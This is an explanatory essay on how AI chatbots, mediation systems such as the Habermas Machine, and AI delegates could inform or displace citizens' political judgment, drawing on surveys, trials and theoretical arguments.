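Long before chatbots, voters relied on their party, their newspaper or a relative who had read the pamphlets. Millions of Germans and Dutch people use the voting-advice tools Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, which compare users' answers to a questionnaire with the parties' positions. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, note that newer tools such as wahl.chat replace the fixed questionnaire with AI that explains the parties' programmes. If democracy can survive voters following a newspaper's endorsement, it can probably also survive them following better advice from AI.

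AI could make citizens less dependent on politicians. In *AI and democracy*, Lionel Page (2026) suggests that people could use AI agents to check whether a politician's statement is supported by the evidence and consistent with what the politician said before. Politicians who expected this might make fewer dubious claims. Page also points to a 2016 Brazilian project whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament for the public to examine.

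AI is fairly good at checking factual claims. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested one chatbot designed to lean left and another designed to lean right. The left-leaning one labelled 88–91% of headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80–91%, depending on the study and on whether the headlines were true. But Page says this hopeful view holds only if the AI serves each user's interests and AI companies have little central influence over what it tells people.

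That condition will be hard to meet while a few companies supply most of the chatbots. A change to a popular model can alter the advice that people of every political persuasion receive, whereas a newspaper that changes its editorial line affects its own readers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that a search engine lists different sources, while a chatbot gives a single fluent answer.

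Chatbots also give their advice in private. A newspaper endorses publicly, so its rivals can attack the endorsement, and a party has to defend its programme on television. Nobody on the other side of the referendum hears what the chatbot told Joan, so nobody can answer it. She can ask for the opposing case, but she has to think to ask.

Finally, different chatbots can repeat the same mistake. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up its survey data. By then, major poll aggregators had used its numbers, and Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found that the firm had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. The fake polls fooled people too, so AI was not solely to blame. One aggregator publicly removed 17 of the polls from its averages, but a voter who had heard the numbers from a chatbot would probably never learn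 of the correction.

### A thousand voters and one AI

Condorcet's jury theorem lets us calculate how much shared errors matter. In the hypothetical example below, 1,001 voters face a question with a right answer, and an AI gets it right 90% of the time.

| What voters do | Chance that the majority is right, if each voter alone is right 55% of the time | The same, if each voter alone is right 45% of the time |
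|---|---|---|
| All judge independently | 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 follow the AI, the rest judge independently | 94% | 57% |
| 200 follow the AI, the rest judge independently | 90% | 90% |
| All follow the AI | 90% | 90% |

In the 55% column, each voter who follows the AI becomes more likely to be right, but the majority becomes less likely to be right. If 200 voters follow the AI and it is wrong, only about 441 of the other 801 will vote correctly, short of the 501 needed for a majority. At this level of voter accuracy, once more than one voter in eleven follows the AI, the majority will usually be wrong whenever the AI is. If voters are right only 45% of the time, following the AI makes the majority far more likely to be right.

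The 99.9% figure assumes independent errors, but real voters read the same papers, belong to the same parties and talk to each other. Suppose the 1,001 voters get their opinions from five news outlets with equal audiences, each independently right 55% of the time. The majority is right only about 59% of the time, and following the AI would raise that to 90%. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against relying on AI in an actual democracy.

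It is a better argument for having several AI systems. If voters divide equally among three AIs, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, the majority is right 97% of the time. The Wedgewood case suggests that real chatbots' errors are less independent than that.

Scrutiny would help even more. If all 1,001 voters consult the same AI, but each independently has a 55% chance of catching its mistake, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, as long as voters rarely reject good advice. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority does no better than the AI alone. Even 55% may be optimistic, because people in the persuasion experiments who heard more false claims were hardly more suspicious. This arithmetic applies to the value of the village's safety only if that question also has a right answer.

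### How accurate the answers are

The best evidence on whether chatbots inform voters comes from Britain. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 adults conducted in the four days after the 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their choice. On a separate question about sources used over the previous four weeks, only 9% of respondents named chatbots, compared with 54% for television.

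Luettgau and colleagues also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Research increased belief in the true claims and reduced belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount with either tool. The estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and search engine users in about 20. In a further trial, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing views did not change these results.

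Other experiments mostly agree. In Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning*, Americans looked into crime rates and vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no internet help and about as much as those who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot based on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures. Its users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than voters who used an ordinary digital guide. However, Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* reported that searching with a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

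These studies support the use of AI to learn facts. BallotBot's effect on overconfidence is especially welcome, because people who know the limits of their knowledge are more willing to revise their beliefs. But researchers told the British participants to investigate a topic, which is what Joan does when she asks for facts. The trials provide little evidence about people who want to know how to vote and read only the first line of the answer.

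Chatbots do worse on the practical details of voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on more than 150,000 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 close races in the 2026 midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A study with a stricter standard, described in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), found nearly a third of answers incomplete or outdated.

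A wrong polling date has little effect on a citizen's control over their political beliefs, but it can stop them from acting on those beliefs, which is a direct loss of political agency. This error is also one of the easiest to avoid, because election offices publish the correct date.

Peters and colleagues test something closer to Coeckelbergh's concern. They use his concept of epistemic agency to derive a standard for chatbots, which they call "epistemic modesty". A chatbot meets it by representing its evidence faithfully, describing it without taking sides, and sounding no more certain than the evidence allows. They gave three models passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked where each party stood. In the German test, the models scored 97% on average when the evidence was clear, 86% when the relevant passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and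 80% when two passages contradicted each other. Other AI models scored the answers without human checks, and the test did not measure the answers' effect on citizens.

When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state the party's position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually said that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen, yet Peters and colleagues counted them as failures. That seems harsh, since a reader who knows that an answer lacks support can decide how much to trust it. The failures on contradictory evidence are more troubling because, in the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen frequently went with whichever passage came first, often without warning readers that another passage contradicted it.

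## Whether AI can support public deliberation without replacing citizens

Joan was alone when she consulted her chatbot about the dam. Some deliberative democrats hope that AI will help many more citizens debate such questions with each other.

### The problem of numbers

Landemore argues in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* that real discussion stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, so in larger groups a few people have to deliberate on behalf of everyone else.

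In Joshua Cohen's early account of deliberative democracy, all citizens would reason together, with no division of labour. Habermas thought this neither possible nor desirable for a whole society. His model has two tracks. Parliaments, courts and agencies deliberate under strict rules and make the decisions, while everyone else argues freely in newspapers, clubs and cafés and so supplies the agenda. Landemore asks why we should trust an agenda that comes out of unregulated debate, in which some people have far more power than others and some never get a hearing. She wants a third track between these two, where large numbers of ordinary citizens would deliberate in an organised way.

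France made a rough attempt at large-scale public deliberation in 2019, when President Macron launched the Great National Debate in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. In two months, about 500,000 people went to some 10,000 local meetings, about 1,400 people, most of them chosen at random, sat in regional assemblies, and a government website collected 1.9 million contributions. Landemore estimates that 1.5% of the population took part. Much of it wasn't deliberation, because people couldn't reply to each other on the website. The local meetings had no facilitators, and they attracted too many men, retired people and Macron supporters and far too few of the working-class people who had started the protests.

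The regional assemblies impressed Landemore most. She imagines enrolling all 67 million French people in assemblies of 100, then reshuffling them until everyone has met everyone else. Each round would introduce a person to at most 99 others, so this would take about 677,000 rounds, or nearly 2,800 years at a day and a half per round. Landemore would settle for enrolling 10–15% of the population, which in France means at least 67,000 assemblies.

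Trained staff for that many assemblies would be very expensive, so Landemore suggests using AI to moderate discussions, translate, check facts and group similar arguments. It could also pass promising ideas from one assembly to another and detect when a discussion has become repetitive.

She therefore answers the question in her title with a yes, with reservations. She gives up the ideal of everybody deliberating with everybody, and even the approximations would be slow and costly. An AI that spreads popular ideas could also spread hostility to immigrants, so she suggests an ethics committee to monitor it. She also opposes having AI simply add up opinions people have written down separately. As a deliberative democrat, she thinks even a perfect picture of public opinion could only be a starting point.

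Another reservation, which seems at least as important, is that AI can make assemblies cheaper to run but can't give citizens the day and a half they need to take part.

### The Habermas Machine

Landemore's example of adding up separate opinions was research at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. That research led to the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in the journal *Science* in 2024. It is the best-known system for AI mediation, the use of an LLM to draft statements that a divided group may be able to accept. It works like this:

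1. Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predictions as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election and returns the leading drafts.
4. The participants rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner in writing.
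5. The system produces new drafts in response, the participants rank them, and the group chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine wrote them in seconds rather than minutes. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. The first drafts reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, while the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

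Participants keep much of the control because they write the opinions, criticise the drafts and vote, but the model decides which drafts they vote on. If a group of five splits three to two between two drafts, mispredicting one person's preference can be enough for the model to rank the wrong draft first. Participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed when a chatbot gave them false information.

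Critics point out that the participants never talk to each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by the system's developers, accepts that this may reduce trust and empathy, but notes that people may speak more frankly when nobody in the group is watching. It also asks critics to consider how face-to-face meetings disadvantage everyone they leave out. Critics also complain that agreed statements may be vague, and the essay replies that the system can also report exactly what a group disagrees about.

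It is less clear that the method would work at a larger scale. The developers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then repeating the process with groups of tables. Residents could inspect the statement at every level, so errors would be easier to find. The views of small minorities might still be lost early. If 50 of the 1,000 residents share a concern and are seated at random, about 60% of tables will have nobody with that concern, and most of the others will have just one person.

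The developers don't claim to have solved this. They also leave open whether people would state their opinions honestly if real money or power depended on the result.

### A result that losers can check

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge such projects by six democratic values:

- equality: every citizen has the same standing in collective decisions
- authorisation: people in power have citizens' permission and answer to them
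- participation: taking part in politics is itself part of a good life
- conciliation: people with opposed interests can live with the outcome
- transformation: citizens change their preferences by engaging with each other
- collective intelligence: many minds together make better decisions

They apply these to four uses of LLMs.

| Use | What it might add | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising consultations and debates | Governments could take in far more of what people say | Summaries may distort views or drop unusual ones |
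| Aggregating opinions into a shared statement | New compromises | Losers can't inspect how the model reached its result |
| Representing individual voters | A say in more decisions for little effort | Citizens stop taking part and stop influencing each other |
| Facilitating discussion | Calmer, better-organised debate online | The shortage is of willing citizens, not of moderators |

Some of these worries would remain however good the models became. Suppose Joan's side loses a majority vote. She can understand the rule and check the count. But if an LLM had announced which policy best reflected everyone's views, she couldn't trace how it reached that answer, and a second run might give a different one. Lazar and Manuali conclude that people with opposed interests need a procedure that is simple, secure and open to challenge, and that LLMs are the wrong kind of tool for this.

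That argument seems right about letting a model pick the winner, but it is much less persuasive against letting a model write the options. Few voters know who drafted a bill, and they don't need to if their representatives can amend it and the vote is open. Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI drafting would add much, because politics has no shortage of proposals. But a popular idea can fail at the ballot box because of a badly chosen clause, and a tool that finds better wording would be useful in such cases.

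There is some evidence that AI can help people accept decisions they disagree with. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had 181 people consider proposals such as a $30 minimum wage. Some explored a chart of other people's predicted positions and heard recordings of them describing their own experiences to an AI interviewer. All the participants encountered decisions that went against their preferences. Those who used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate and understood other people's views better, though they weren't consistently keener to engage with them. People might also accept a rigged procedure's result if the recordings moved them, so the study doesn't show whether people on the losing side have good reason to accept a decision, which is the question Lazar and Manuali raise.

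Their other objections concern performance. They cite tests in which LLMs invented material, handled long documents badly and subtly changed the meaning of public comments on AI policy, but they surveyed the field in mid-2024 and models have improved greatly since. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 finding that LLM summaries still under-represent minority views and vary with the order of the input. Under-representing these views matters because the most useful replies to a consultation are often the few from people whom the policy would seriously harm.

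Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs out of formal decisions but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where citizens get information, argue and hold leaders to account. There, LLMs could reorder social media feeds, translate, simplify official language and answer questions. This restriction protects the vote but does less to protect epistemic agency, because citizens form most of their political beliefs in the informal sphere. For example, X's algorithm moved its users' opinions to the right without being part of any formal decision.

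### AI delegates

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a much larger role for AI. Every citizen would have an AI delegate that learns their political views and votes on each bill for them. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in at any time. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes delegates that consult their owners when unsure, and ballots with hundreds of items.

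The best argument for AI delegates is that citizens have so little say now. A voter shares a representative with a whole district, including people who disagree with her on most issues, and can vote to replace that representative only every few years. A delegate would work for her alone, and she could correct it the same day. People who rarely vote, who tend to be poorer, might gain most. Even Lazar and Manuali think delegates could represent voters more faithfully than many politicians do, and that the experiment is worth trying.

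But a delegate can represent only the views its owner has, and Joan had no settled priorities about the dam until she argued with her neighbours. Regular interviews could keep the delegate up to date with her views, but they couldn't replace the arguments that would have changed her mind or might have changed her neighbours' minds. AI Frontiers adds that people may start to believe the AI's account of what they want. The delegate's predictions would then come true because it had made them, and Joan would have less control over her beliefs, although her vote would count more often.

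It is also hard for a citizen to check her AI delegate. With 300 items on a ballot and 95% accuracy, it would cast about 15 votes against her wishes, and she wouldn't know which. If such errors are independent, they seldom change results. When 60% of citizens support a measure, about 59% of the votes will still favour it. Shared errors are more dangerous, because if most delegates run on the same model and it misclassifies a quarter of the supporters as opponents, the same measure gets 45% and fails.

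Lavi's replies to the political risks are weak. Lavi suggests that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and may not need it once power is widely shared. But a secret ballot also protects people from employers, relatives and vote buyers, and the record a delegate has to keep of its owner's opinions could weaken that protection. Lavi admits that leaders would have to build the system and then give up power to it, but argues, in a version of Pascal's wager, that a model nobody develops has no chance at all. That wager works only if trying can't make things much worse, and someone who hacked the delegate system could steal millions of votes at once.

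In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans divided budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an AI delegate that had interviewed them, or gave an interview to a single AI that then wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also rated the delegate process about as fair as joining in, and generally agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately. This undercuts Lazar and Manuali's claim that reliable delegates are infeasible, at least for a simple budget.

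Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches the results from one of their questionnaires, but on the ten-point scale, delegates closed only a little over half of the gap.

Participants changed their own preferred budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part themselves and by 13.9 when they sent a delegate. So delegation didn't stop people from changing their minds, though some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency from answering the same question twice. More importantly, no participant argued with another person. The study compared two ways of dealing with AI agents, so it doesn't measure what citizens lose when they no longer deal with each other.

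In 5,947 further discussions among AI agents alone, delegates got more of what their simulated owners wanted if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated demands in numbers. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Even if everyone had an equal vote, people who could afford a better model might therefore get more of what they wanted. Everyone would also have a reason to make their own delegate more stubborn. But when asked to write a policy in words, the agents agreed at the first opportunity every time, which suggests that they had not worked through their disagreements.

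### Do citizens want AI in the discussion?

Many people are reluctant to join deliberation that uses AI, at least before they have tried it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described tasks such as summarising and fact-checking to 1,850 Germans and randomly varied whether a human or an AI would do them. People were less willing to join a discussion, and expected it to be worse, when an AI did the task. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI-penalty", and it was modest, at about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for expected quality.

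The detailed results are a bigger problem for Landemore's plan than the average result. Respondents were especially reluctant to have AI summarise and organise arguments, the use theorists most want, but they accepted AI fact-checkers about as readily as human ones. The penalty was concentrated among people who see AI as risky or of little benefit. If these people don't take part, AI will bring more people into deliberation but make the participants less representative of the public.

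These were reactions to short descriptions, and participants in the Habermas Machine study mostly liked the process. But people decide whether to take part before they experience it.

### Where help becomes replacement

Enríquez and colleagues think AI should lower the barriers to deliberation without making anyone's judgments for them. They cite an experiment in which an LLM suggested politer wording to people arguing about politics. The conversations improved, and participants' policy views didn't shift. In another, an LLM asked people to spell out the arguments for their positions and supplied none of its own. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt no less in control.

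To guard against over-reliance, Enríquez and colleagues recommend that:

- people approve whatever an AI writes for them
- the AI offer several options instead of one recommendation
- AI help be optional, not the default
- designers add some friction, so that accepting the AI's conclusion isn't the easiest thing to do

Making AI optional might also bring back some of the sceptics in the German survey. Asking people to approve a text is a weaker safeguard, because they can do so as carelessly as Joan read the first line of her chatbot's answer.

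Enríquez and colleagues also distinguish AI that finds a consensus in what people have said from AI that generates one, and they consider the second kind riskier. The distinction is hard to apply. The Habermas Machine generates its statements, yet Enríquez and colleagues list it among the tools that identify agreement. A system that only selects existing comments still determines which ones people see, and every summary is new text that somebody has to trust.

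How people use an AI tool is better evidence of whether it replaces their judgment than what kind of tool it is. Citizens are probably still judging for themselves if groups often reject or rewrite the AI's drafts and members can afterwards explain in their own words why they support the result. A group that accepts nearly every first draft is probably leaving the judgment to the AI. Researchers could measure how often groups reject or rewrite drafts and whether members can explain their support, and Enríquez and colleagues call for standard ways to assess whether people keep their agency.

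Whether AI replaces citizens' deliberation also depends on what they would have done without it. No one was going to read all 1.9 million contributions to the French website, so an accurate AI summary does not take the place of any deliberation. But if ten neighbours could meet to argue about the dam and send AI delegates instead, the AI has replaced their deliberation.
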